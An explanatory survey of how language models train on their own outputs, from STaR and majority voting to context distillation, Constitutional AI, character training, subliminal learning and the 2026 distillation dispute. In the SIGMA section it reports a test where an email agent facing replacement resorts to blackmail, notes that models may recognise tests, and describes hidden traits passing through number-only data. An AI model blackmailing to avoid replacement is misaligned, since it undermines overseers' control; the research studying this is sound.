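Later estimates of how often right answers rest on bad reasoning vary widely. For *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), human reviewers checked 117 correct answers to olympiad problems and found sound reasoning behind only 49.6% of them. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports flawed reasoning behind 50% to 69% of three small models' correct answers. The model with the highest rate also wrote the longest explanations, which may just have given it more chances to make mistakes.

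Many of these mistakes may not matter. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examines 24 responses that contained an error but reached the right answer, and finds that the argument for the answer failed in only two. In the others, the model had corrected a false start, made a mistake in a side remark, or made a calculation error that didn't affect the result. But even much stronger models sometimes reach right answers through faulty reasoning. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) used 32 questions whose correct answers from a baseline model had all relied on faulty reasoning. The same fault appeared in 4 of 29 correct answers from GPT-5-thinking and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. The questions were chosen to provoke the problem, so the rates on ordinary questions are probably lower.

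Developers still use the answer filter, usually along with other checks. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), which describes a model for agents in the physical world, uses a recipe close to STaR's. After some reinforcement learning, the model writes four chains of reasoning per question. The developers keep the chains that pass an answer check and two other filters, then train the original pretrained model on these chains, which number about a million.

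In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) describe discarding failed attempts as a standard method for training agents, but note that a failed attempt at a hard programming task may contain many good steps. They had a second language model judge each step, and kept the bad steps as context without training the student to produce them. This improved the share of solved tasks by 3.7%, compared with 2.4% for discarding failed attempts entirely. Because a second model does the judging, this is an external form of φ.

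### LMSI: keeping the most common answer

Even without an answer key, a model's answers can be compared with one another. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced majority voting, which returns the most common answer from many sampled chains of reasoning. It also suggested using the vote to produce training data. Huang, Gu and colleagues did this with PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model, in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (2022).

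LMSI samples 32 reasoning chains for each question at a temperature of 0.7. One question is about the cost of a meal with a $10 appetizer, four main dishes at $20 each and a 20% tip. Of the three chains printed in the paper, two correctly reach $108, while the third omits the appetizer and reaches $96. LMSI keeps the first two for training and discards the third because $108 is the most common answer, and it would do the same if $96 were correct.

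Each surviving chain becomes four training examples, with or without worked examples in the prompt and with or without the reasoning in the response. One question can therefore supply up to 128 examples. Here φ is the vote, and only the questions and a few hand-written worked examples come from outside. (One of those, as printed, contains the line "35 - 2 = 35" and then gives the correct answer, 33. An answer key would have passed it too.)

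The table gives PaLM's accuracy in percent, first for a single response and then for a majority vote. DROP requires calculations about a passage of text, ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA are multiple-choice tests, and ANLI requires judging whether one statement follows from another.

| Test | Single, before | Single, after | Vote, before | Vote, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 56.5 | 73.5 | 74.4 | 82.1 |
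| DROP | 70.6 | 76.2 | 78.2 | 83.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 85.2 | 88.3 | 88.7 | 89.8 |
| OpenBookQA | 86.4 | 93.0 | 90.0 | 94.4 |
| ANLI-A2 | 58.9 | 65.3 | 64.5 | 66.5 |
| ANLI-A3 | 60.6 | 67.3 | 63.4 | 67.9 |

After training, a single response on GSM8K was nearly as accurate as the vote had been before, and the vote itself improved from 74.4% to 82.1%. Copying the old vote into the weights would explain the first result but not the second. Perhaps the surviving chains contain the model's more reliable ways of reasoning, and training on thousands of them makes the model use these on new questions too. Two other results fit this explanation. A model trained on the majority answers without the reasoning gained much less on GSM8K, reaching 61.6% with a single response. And after training on all six sets of questions together, PaLM also improved on six other tests, by 1 to about 10 points.

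Training also made the responses less varied, and the best temperature for voting rose from 0.7 to 1.2. The best temperature also rose in Zhang and colleagues' toy model of code.

### When the most common answer is wrong

The table shows what happens on two questions if the model learns its training data perfectly and takes enough samples that the vote shares match its probabilities. The probability not listed is spread over rarer wrong answers.

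| | Question A | Question B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, before training | 60% | 35% |
| Most common wrong answer, before training | 10% | 45% |
| Right answer, after training on the majority | 100% | 0% |
| Right answer, after training with an answer key | 100% | 100% |

On question A, about 19 of 32 samples give the right answer, and each wrong answer appears only about three times. The vote picks the right answer, and training removes the mistakes. On question B, a third of the samples reached the right answer before training, but the vote picks a wrong one, so training removes the correct solutions. The next round can't repair this, because all the samples now agree on the wrong answer.

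On question B, taking more samples makes the majority vote more likely to be wrong. With 32 samples, the wrong answer wins about 70% of the time, the right one wins about 23% of the time, and the rest are ties. With 1,000 samples, the wrong answer almost always wins.

The right answer can win the vote without a majority, as long as it gets more votes than any other answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right only 30% of the time, where the correct answer can still win if the errors are scattered. Voting therefore assumes that a model's mistakes agree with each other less often than its correct answers do. This is plausible for arithmetic slips, which can produce many different wrong answers, but much less plausible for common misconceptions or trick questions.

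PaLM's majority vote was right on 74.4% of the GSM8K test questions, so it was probably wrong on about a quarter of the training questions. Huang and colleagues found that wrong majorities tended to be smaller. LMSI keeps every chain that agrees with the majority, so a doubtful question with 12 agreeing chains gets less weight in training than a question with 30.

Huang and colleagues also tried UL2, a smaller public model, and found much smaller gains. Its single-response accuracy rose from 5.4% to 6.1% on GSM8K and fell from 35.9% to 35.4% on ANLI-A2. They attribute the difference to model size. A more direct reason, at least for GSM8K, may be that UL2's majority answer was right on only 6.4% of the test questions, so most of its training data must have been wrong.

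Majority voting is still used to choose training examples and as a reward in reinforcement learning. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) uses it to train a judge, a model that compares answers to questions about images. The model answers each question 16 times, and its majority answer is paired with a different answer as the preferred and rejected examples for training. On two tests, judges trained this way beat those trained on pairs chosen with an answer key, by 8.6% and 9.5%. Part of the advantage came from voting having kept more examples, and performance fell when the two training sets were the same size.

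A majority vote works only if the answers are short enough to compare. *Self-Verified Distillation* has the model run three checks on longer solutions. The model first guesses the question from the solution and compares its guess with the real question, then looks for errors, and finally judges whether the solution is complete. It repeats these checks, and a solution must pass all three every time.

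### Self-Instruct: writing the tasks too

STaR and LMSI both need a supply of questions, though LMSI can write some of its own. In one experiment, PaLM saw ten real GSM8K questions, wrote new ones, and kept those on which its answers mostly agreed. Training on these raised its single-response accuracy from 56.5% to 66.2%, while training on the real GSM8K training questions raised it to 73.5%. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) went further and had GPT-3 invent whole new kinds of tasks. They wanted to turn a model that only continues text into one that follows instructions.

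Self-Instruct started with 175 tasks written by the researchers and their colleagues, each with an instruction and an example. To produce new instructions, the researchers gave GPT-3 a list of eight existing ones to continue, six written by people and two by the model. GPT-3 then labelled each new task according to whether it was a classification task, such as sorting reviews into positive and negative. For most tasks, it wrote an input and then the answer. For classification tasks, it wrote the answer first and then a matching input, because otherwise too many inputs had the same answer. For example, when the task was to detect grammatical errors, it usually wrote sentences without any.

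The main filter compares each new instruction with all the earlier ones using ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps, and compares its length with the lengths of the texts. "Write a short story about a dog" and "Write a short story about a cat" share six of their seven words, for a score of 0.86. "Write a poem about a cat" scores 0.62 against the first. Self-Instruct accepts an instruction only if all its scores are below 0.7, so if it already had the dog instruction, it would reject the one for a story about a cat and could accept the one for a poem. Other rules remove tasks that mention images, answers that repeat the input, and identical inputs with different answers.

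φ therefore selects for variety and correct form. None of the rules can tell whether an answer is right. The seed tasks and the rules themselves came from people.

GPT-3 generated 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples, at a cost of about $600. One of the researchers checked a random 200. The instruction made sense in 92% of cases, but the answer was acceptable in only 58%, and every part was acceptable in 54%. One instruction was "The house on fire! go!", and GPT-3 answered another, "What is your salary?", with Python code.

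Fine-tuning on this material nevertheless raised GPT-3's score from 6.8 to 39.9 on 119 unfamiliar language tasks, scored from 0 to 100 by overlap with reference answers. InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained with human demonstrations and private user data, scored 40.8. On 252 practical tasks, such as writing emails, there was a gap of 5% between how often human judges found the fine-tuned model's responses acceptable and how often they accepted InstructGPT's, which did better.

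Training on so many wrong answers could still help, partly because GPT-3 started from such a low score. The original model usually wrote irrelevant, repetitive text and failed to stop when it should, so it scored far below T5-LM, a much smaller model that also had no instruction training and reached 25.7. GPT-3 could already do many of the tasks when its prompt contained examples. Fine-tuning taught it to do them from the instruction alone, and even a wrong answer shows what a response should look like. On the 119 tasks, the gains levelled off after a few hundred instructions, which also suggests that the model was mostly learning how to respond to instructions.

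The accuracy of the answers still mattered. When a later version of InstructGPT rewrote the answers to the same tasks, a model trained on them did 10% better on the practical tasks. The original answers were also short, averaging 19 words, and Xu and colleagues report that models trained on Self-Instruct data tend to give short or indirect responses.

*REFINE-AF* (2025) still starts from the original 175 tasks to produce instructions with small open models. In other work, the checking has changed most. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, the model builds programming tasks from public code and recorded work sessions. One agent designs a task, another sets up the software and writes tests, and several more try to solve it. A further agent then looks for errors and loopholes, and unsatisfactory tasks go back for repair. The developers also train the model to write better tasks by rewarding tasks that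 are both difficult and correct. They used standard training algorithms and attribute essentially all of the model's gains in this stage to better tasks and environments.

If something outside the model supplies the right answers, the model that writes the tasks may not need to be especially strong. In *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model wrote short programs, an interpreter ran them to get the correct output, and the model trained on the results. It gained an average of 10.9 passes on a 46-question exam. When a 27-billion-parameter model wrote the tasks instead, the gain was 11.2. Six or seven runs of each kind are too few to rule out a modest difference, and tasks this simple leave a stronger writer little room to do better.

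## The same model with better instructions as the teacher

When STaR gave its model the right answer as a hint, it removed the hint before training, so the model learned to reach the answer unaided. Context distillation does the same with a whole prompt. A model answers questions with helpful instructions or examples in its prompt, then trains to give the same answers without them. This doesn't require checking the answers, because the improvement comes from the prompt. The outside information usually comes from the people who write the prompt, which can be as short as a list of rules.

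### Training a prompt into the weights

Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic described the technique in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They wanted a language model to act as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, and found that a prompt of 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words long, partly achieved this. But such a prompt takes up part of the limited text a model can process at once, and it requires extra computation each time it is used.

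Fine-tuning on the conversations themselves has a different effect. If a prompt contains the numbers from 1 to 63, the model expects 64 next. If it trains on that list instead, it learns that such lists are common, but it doesn't begin its next text with 64. Askell and colleagues therefore trained the model to behave as if the prompt were present, by minimising

L(θ) = KL(p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X))

C is the prompt, X is a piece of text, p₀ is the original model with its weights fixed, and θ stands for the student's weights. X came from a large body of ordinary text, so the model supplied only the probabilities. In the later methods described here, the model also writes the text.

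A model that trains on its own unfiltered samples gets an average update of zero. Here the update doesn't cancel, because the teacher sees C and the student doesn't. At each position, training changes the student's raw score for a token v in proportion to

p₀(v | C) − p_θ(v)

Suppose the model gives the word "Sorry" a probability of 0.7 with the prompt and 0.2 without it. Training raises the student's score for "Sorry" in proportion to the difference, 0.5 at first, and stops once the student also gives the word 0.7.

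Distillation reduced the toxicity of the model's text about as much as prompting did. Contractors who talked to both the distilled and prompted models preferred the prompted one about 53% of the time, which is weak evidence that distillation lost some quality.

*Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022) turned this into a general method with separate prompts for teacher and student. The table shows a simplified version of one of the paper's experiments, on addition, from generation to training.

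| Step | Text |
|---|---|
| Raw question, x | 48 + 37 |
| Teacher's prompt, T(x) | Instructions to write out each step, then "48 + 37" |
| Teacher's output, y | "8 + 7 = 15, write 5, carry 1. 4 + 3 + 1 = 8. Answer: 85" |
| Part kept for training, f(y) | "85" |
| Student's prompt, S(x) | "48 + 37 =" |
| Student's target | "85" |

Training maximises the average of log p_θ(f(y) | S(x)) over many questions, with y sampled from the fixed teacher. Here the processing function φ is the extractor f, which removes the working but checks nothing, so the student would have learned 75 if the teacher had written it.

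The teacher in the addition experiment was a small model that had already trained on 500 written-out sums. It added numbers of up to eight digits with 93% accuracy when it wrote out the steps. The student's accuracy without writing out the steps rose from 0% to 95%, compared with 72% and 61% for two other ways of using the same training data. On ten language tasks, a teacher with full instructions scored 43.4 for overlap with reference answers, while a student without instructions improved from 9.0 to 34.7. Snell and colleagues treat the teacher's score as a rough upper limit because the student can only learn what the prompt adds.

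Context distillation can also get more out of a few examples than training on them directly. A model with eight examples of database queries in its prompts taught a student that scored 27.9% on new queries. Training directly on the eight examples gave 18.9%. The prompted model invented and answered further questions, so the student had much more training data.

The context can also be a document. *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* (2024) uses the method to teach a model new facts from raw text. In *RoDeL* (2026), a teacher answers synthetic questions with a document in its prompt, and a small add-on to the model's weights learns to give the same answers without the document.

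### Constitutional AI

The 14 conversations gave the model examples of how to behave. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used written principles instead. They wanted to train an assistant to refuse harmful requests and explain why, without using human labels that mark responses as harmful.

In the first stage, the model corrects its own responses. In one example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The program then tells the model to identify what is harmful in this response, and the model writes that hacking the network would invade the neighbour's privacy. When told to rewrite the response, the model advises against the idea. The training example contains only the user's question and the rewritten response. The model revises each response four times, each time using a principle drawn at random from a set of 16.

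The teacher here was a model already trained with human feedback to be helpful, while the student started from a pretrained model, so the two were closely related but not identical. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were still generally less harmful. For large models, asking for a revision without a critique worked about as well. The improvement seems to have come mostly from the instruction to remove harmful content and only slightly from the model's diagnosis of its own mistakes.

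The second stage is reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The model from the first stage generates two responses to each question. A feedback model, usually a pretrained one, takes both responses and a principle as input and gives the probability that each response is the better one. A preference model is trained on these probabilities and then scores responses during reinforcement learning.

Crowdworkers compared the resulting models in conversation. At 52 billion parameters, the model from the second stage was less harmful than one trained entirely on human feedback about helpfulness and harmlessness, and it was also less harmful at any given level of helpfulness. The model from the first stage alone was more harmful than the one trained on human feedback.

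The comparison somewhat favoured the new method because Bai and colleagues told the crowdworkers to prefer an explained refusal to an evasive one. The workers whose labels had trained the rival model had chosen the more harmless response, which rewarded evasion. With too much training, some models became harsh or added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their responses.

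People still wrote the principles, the worked examples of critiques and comparisons, and 42,496 of the 182,831 prompts meant to provoke harmful responses. They also supplied 135,296 helpfulness comparisons, so only the harmlessness labels came from a model.

### Self-Align

Constitutional AI needs a model that can already follow instructions. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*, started from LLaMA-65B, which had only pretraining. Their method, Self-Align, has four stages:

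1. The model writes questions with the Self-Instruct procedure, extended to cover topics on which models tend to fail, such as future events.
2. It answers them with 16 principles and five worked examples in its prompt. Before each answer it writes "internal thoughts" about which principles apply. For a question about who is president in 2025, the worked example cites the rules on helpfulness, candour and dated knowledge, and then explains that the assistant's knowledge ends in 2021.
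3. The original model trains on the questions and answers alone, without the principles, examples or thoughts.
4. The new model tends to answer too briefly, so it gets a prompt that encourages detailed answers. The original model then trains on those answers, without the prompt.

Stages 3 and 4 are both context distillation. People wrote only the 195 seed prompts, the principles and the worked examples, which total fewer than 300 lines.

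On a test of choosing the more helpful, honest or harmless of two answers, LLaMA scored 77%, the model from stage 3 scored 85% and ChatGPT scored 87%. Stage 4 lowered the score to 83%, although it made the answers more informative. Sun and colleagues call this loss a "verbose tax" and do not determine its cause. The final model also did worse than Vicuna, a much smaller model trained on ChatGPT's conversations, when GPT-4 judged their answers.

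Sun and colleagues report that their trained model did better on alignment benchmarks than the original model with the principles in its prompt. Askell and colleagues' contractors had slightly preferred the prompted model to the trained one, so it is unclear whether either ranking holds in general. Sun and colleagues' trained model still sometimes made up information, which the principles forbid.

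### RLCD: one prompt for good answers and one for bad

Small models are poor judges of response quality. In *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023), when LLaMA-7B supplied the AI feedback, the resulting preference model matched human judgments of which response was less harmful only 35.6% of the time, which is worse than chance. Two responses to the same prompt are often about equally good, so it is hard for a weak judge to identify the better one.

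Their alternative removes the judge. For each conversation, the model writes one response to a prompt that cues a harmless reply and another to a prompt that cues a harmful one. The two prompts differ in as few words as possible, to avoid other differences between the responses. The program always labels the first response as better, regardless of their content, and the labeled pairs are used to train a preference model for reinforcement learning. This preference model matched human judgments 52.4% of the time, still close to chance.

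Human judges compared the final RLCD models with models trained on AI feedback and models trained by context distillation, which used only the responses to the good prompt. The table gives RLCD's average score on a scale from 1 to 8, where 4.5 is a tie.

| Model that wrote the responses | RLCD compared with | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Story outlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | AI feedback | 5.62 | 5.88 | 5.97 |
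| LLaMA-7B | Context distillation | 4.51 | 5.73 | 5.67 |
| LLaMA-30B | AI feedback | 4.71 | 4.51 | 4.76 |
| LLaMA-30B | Context distillation | 4.80 | 5.72 | 5.78 |

The student was LLaMA-7B in every row, so only the first two rows show a model teaching itself. In those rows, RLCD clearly beat AI feedback but only tied with context distillation on harmlessness. With the 30B model as the teacher, most of RLCD's advantage over AI feedback disappeared, and GPT-4 preferred the outlines from AI feedback by 64% to 36%.

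Yang and colleagues also tested a version of RLCD that kept the contrasting responses but had the model choose the better one. The 7B model could not reliably recognise a worse answer, although it could write one on request. On harmlessness, GPT-4 preferred the original RLCD to this version 86% of the time at 7B, but only 55% of the time at 30B.

People wrote 16 pairs of contrasting phrases for harmlessness, one pair for helpfulness and three for outlines. Yang and colleagues also used about 40,000 existing conversations or story ideas for each task.

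### Character and written specifications in 2025 and 2026

The documents have since grown far beyond 16 principles. The constitution that Anthropic uses for its Claude models has about 20,000 words and is used in both supervised training and reinforcement learning (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026, on the podcast *Scaling Laws*). The companies have not published full details of how they train character, so Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) built an open version, described in *Open Character Training*.

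The researchers wrote a constitution of about ten first-person statements for each of 11 personas, including a humorous, a loving and a malicious one. The first stage used an external teacher, GLM 4.5 Air, which answered questions in character. The student answered the same questions without the constitution, and training raised the probability of the teacher's answers relative to the student's own. The second stage used no external teacher. Each student wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character, such as a biography of itself, and had 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself, then trained on both.

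To test the result, Maiya and colleagues let the original model answer a question out of character and then asked the trained model to say more. A separate classifier tried to identify the persona from the second response. Training on the self-written material raised the classifier's F1 score, where 1 is perfect, from 0.79 to 0.95 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.66 to 0.86 for Qwen 2.5 7B and from 0.84 to 0.95 for Gemma 3 4B. They did not test the same amount of extra text from another source, so the gain may come from more training on the persona rather than from the student having written the text.

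Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) used no external teacher in *SIGMA*. They gave Qwen 3.6-27B a specification of good conduct, adapted largely from Claude's constitution, and a short list of subject areas and threats. The model wrote 14,274 dilemmas in pairs that differ in one important fact, such as whether someone has authorised an action, along with criteria for judging the responses. It then wrote 16 responses to each dilemma, including its reasoning, with the specification in its prompt. Finally, it judged the responses and was trained on the best one for each dilemma, with the specification removed from the prompt.

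The training dilemmas were single questions, but in the tests the model used tools over many steps. In one test, an email agent learns that the company plans to replace it, and may turn to blackmail or worse. The rate of such behaviour fell from 79.1% to 3.8%. On a test of harmful requests, the average score for carrying them out fell from 22.6 to 14.8, while performance on harmless versions of the tasks stayed the same. The score on a test of difficult science questions also fell, from 85.2% to 82.0%.

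A simpler baseline used context distillation alone. The model wrote plain prompts, answered each one once with the specification in its context, and trained on all the answers without filtering them. In a pilot run, its own judge had rejected nothing. This training reduced misconduct in the email test from 79.1% to 11.6%, compared with 27.2% for a dataset that stronger models had helped write. The elaborate dilemmas and self-judging accounted for the remaining improvement.

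The trained model seems to use the specification from memory. Its reasoning refers to sections that are no longer in the prompt, and when Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues switched the reasoning off, misconduct rose from 3.8% to 38.4%. When the specification lacked its chapter on helpfulness, the model behaved more safely but did worse on harmless tasks, scoring 66.8 instead of the original 76.6. The researchers ran only one round, and they note that models may recognise that they are being tested.

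Anthropic researchers have also studied whether giving reasons for good conduct helps. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same kind of blackmail scenario and, according to Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues, found that training on conversations about ethical advice reduces the misconduct. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) train a model on synthetic documents about its specification before training its behaviour. Two models with identical behavioural training could then adopt different values, depending on which specification the documents discussed.

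### What else the prompt can pass on

A prompt may change more in a model's output than anyone intended, and the student learns from all of it. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an extreme case, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated and extended the experiment, which is a form of context distillation:

1. A system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation, tells the model that it loves an animal, for example wolves.
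2. The model continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. A filter removes every response that contains anything except numbers and separators, leaving 10,000 examples.
4. The same model trains on these without the prompt about wolves.
5. The researchers ask the student about its favourite animal.

They trained most of the students with LoRA, a common method for fine-tuning with limited computing resources. LoRA freezes each large weight matrix and learns two thin matrices whose product is added to it. The rank r is the width of the thin matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, full fine-tuning trains about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA with rank 8 trains about 65,500.

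The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves. Before training, it did so 8.9% of the time. "Qwen" and "ChatGPT" refer to system prompts that tell the model it is the named assistant.

| Student's prompt in training | Prompt in the test | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 20.8% | 50.4% | 22.0% |
| Qwen | Empty | 12.9% | 12.9% | 10.7% |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 97.9% | 95.7% | 17.9% |
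| ChatGPT | Qwen | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.6% |

The effect can therefore be very strong, but it depends on the details of the setup. In the first row, it was weak at very low and very high LoRA ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning. It also usually appeared only when training and testing used the same system prompt. A preference for dolphins never transferred, and Llama 3.1 showed no effect with any animal. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile product of LoRA and the training context.

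Their result may not hold for every kind of training. Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, which they trained through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI does not say how that service fine-tunes models. LoRA is widely used, so an effect limited to it could still matter in practice. The measurements are also rough, since an answer of "wolverine" counts as "wolf".

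The update rule for context distillation explains how plain numbers can contain a signal. If the teacher had no special prompt, training on its samples would on average change nothing. When the prompt is the only difference between teacher and student, any average change in the student must come from the prompt's effect on the digits, apart from the effect of filtering. This fits a finding by Schrodi and colleagues, cited by Nief and colleagues, that the effect on the student depends on the few positions where the prompted teacher picks a different digit, and vanishes when training skips them.

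This doesn't explain why the student starts talking about wolves, since it could learn slightly different digit frequencies instead. One proposal is that a model cannot raise the probability of one token without also raising some unrelated ones, so "owl" and "087" might rise together. Such links would be specific to a model's weights, which may be why the teacher and student need to be related. Maiya and colleagues describe the original finding as being about models from the same pretraining checkpoint.

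A model that teaches itself always meets that condition, so filtering the text for unwanted content may not be enough, because a trait can pass through text that never mentions it. The trait must be present in the teacher and missing from the student, so it probably comes from a new prompt or an intermediate round of training. For example, a prompt full of principles could also make the teacher more prone to flattery, and the student might learn this even from answers about arithmetic. Nief and colleagues did not test that. Their teachers had favourite animals, trees and bands and wrote only numbers, and each student trained for a single round.

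Maiya and colleagues had each student write its own reflections partly because they hoped to benefit from subliminal learning. They used LoRA with rank 64, the rank at which several animal preferences transferred most strongly. But Llama 3.1, in which Nief and colleagues found no subliminal learning, gained about as much from its reflections as the other two models. The reflections also describe the persona openly, so the students could learn it directly from the text.

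Hidden traits are easy to miss because they depend on context. The student trained under the ChatGPT prompt mentioned wolves in nearly 98% of its answers under that prompt, but in fewer than 1% under Qwen's default prompt. A developer who tested it only with the default prompt would have missed the trait.

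## Why do without a stronger teacher

A simpler alternative to having a model learn from itself is to fine-tune it on a better model's answers. This became a popular way to improve open models in 2023. Researchers at Stanford made Alpaca by training LLaMA, Meta's open model, on answers from an OpenAI model. Vicuna's developers trained LLaMA on conversations that users had with ChatGPT and shared online, and estimated that the resulting model had 90% of ChatGPT's quality.

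### Copying style and copying ability

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) doubted such estimates and, in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained their own models to imitate ChatGPT. They collected nearly 90,000 of ChatGPT's answers, most of them already public, and fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on varying amounts of this data. About 70 crowd workers then compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which, and rated roughly 70% of the best model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

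But on tests with known answers, covering factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, the imitators did no better than the models they started from, and sometimes did worse. The table gives scores on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge on which ChatGPT scored 31.

| Training data | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| General ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 factual questions that ChatGPT wrote and answered | 22 | 27 |

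The imitators had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, LLaMA without imitation training also used a list 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained imitator did so 81% of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT used a list 83% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. On one technical question, the imitator's answer had the same structure as ChatGPT's but was completely wrong, which a crowd worker with little time and no expertise could easily miss.

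Gudibande and colleagues attribute the failure to too little data. Their fine-tuning set was about a thousandth the size of a pretraining set, so it could hardly supply the knowledge that LLaMA lacked. They also cite a worry that training a model to state facts it doesn't know teaches it to guess. Training a model on its own answers carries less of this risk, though some of those answers may be wrong.

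The last row of the table limits the conclusion. Imitation worked reasonably well on one narrow skill, and starting with a larger model helped more than adding conversations. The study is therefore evidence against cheap, broad imitation of a much stronger model, but only weak evidence against distillation in general.

### Cost, privacy and permission

Even a teacher that works may be hard to use. Xu and colleagues mention the fees for proprietary models, restricted access, and the need to send data to someone else's servers. To train on patient records, for example, a hospital would have to share them with the company that runs the teacher. A model that teaches itself can stay on the hospital's own machines. Song and Zheng describe self-teaching as an option when a suitable stronger model is unavailable or impractical.

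Contracts can also restrict the use of a stronger model as a teacher. OpenAI's terms restrict using its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms restrict training competing systems without permission. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report, summarises these terms and adds that distillation itself is not illegal.

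Permission to distil became an international dispute in 2026. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which Anthropic does not offer commercially in China. Anthropic attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In some requests, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, much as STaR's hints do. In others, it had Claude grade answers against a rubric, so Claude supplied φ rather than the answers. Anthropic does not object to distillation itself, and says that leading laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller ones.

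In September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA took up the accusation in a joint advisory. They described distillation campaigns as "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' development strategy, as quoted by CyberScoop. They also said the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026), an Associated Press story. In November a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models.

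China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and attributed the country's progress to technological self-reliance. Its commerce ministry, in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), called distillation a common and neutral technique that American companies also use. It added that some American companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models, and accused Washington of double standards. According to a US official quoted by AsiaOne, Chinese officials said at talks in July that they were open to acting where the conduct amounted to intellectual property theft, but they made no concrete commitments.

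The two sides disagree about both whether the practice is legitimate and how much it contributed. A US official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason the gap between Chinese and American models has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic's figures can't settle the second question, because they measure how much material a company collected, not how much its model improved. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are of the same order of magnitude as the examples Gudibande and colleagues used when they failed to reproduce ChatGPT. But DeepSeek's exchanges targeted particular skills such as reasoning and grading, and Gudibande and colleagues found that narrow imitation worked.

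A teacher that belongs to somebody else can become unavailable. In an April memo reported in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), White House science adviser Michael Kratsios argued that abilities that depend on distillation may not last as companies get better at detecting it. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) gives some evidence of this, citing an unnamed source who said that better safeguards against distillation had helped delay GLM-5.5, the next flagship model of the Chinese company Z.AI. The company still released GLM-5.4 that month, built on an existing model, so losing a teacher evidently did not stop its work.

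### The ceiling argument

In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us", ABC News reported. Gudibande and colleagues made a similar claim more cautiously in 2023, calling imitators "roughly upper-bounded" by the model they imitate.

First, a student that matches its teacher perfectly, with zero KL divergence between them on every question, will on average get the same score as the teacher on any test of their answers. Second, whoever has the strongest model has no better model to copy, so they need something other than imitation to improve it.

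The first step is sound, but it covers only a perfect match, which real students never reach. For an imperfect student, a standard result called Pinsker's inequality limits the difference in accuracy:

|accuracy of student − accuracy of teacher| ≤ √(KL / 2)

If the KL divergence over whole answers is 0.02, the student's accuracy can differ from the teacher's by at most 10 percentage points. A student whose teacher is right 70% of the time could therefore be right anywhere between 60% and 80% of the time, so the inequality allows the student to do better than its teacher.

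The second step is also weaker than it looks, because "strongest" usually means strongest on average, and a model that leads overall can still learn about chemistry from a specialist.

The ceiling also gives no reason to prefer a self-teacher to an external one. A model that copies its own unaltered predictions has a lower ceiling than one that copies a stronger teacher. What the argument does support is adding something to imitation, such as a verifier, a better prompt or more computation, and a developer can add these to an external teacher as well. (There are separate, formal limits on how far a model can improve by its own judgement.)

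### Students that beat their teachers

Born-again networks showed that a student can beat a teacher of the same design. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) observed the same thing in language models in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, which included some teachers smaller than their students. In these cases the student benefited from not copying its teacher exactly.

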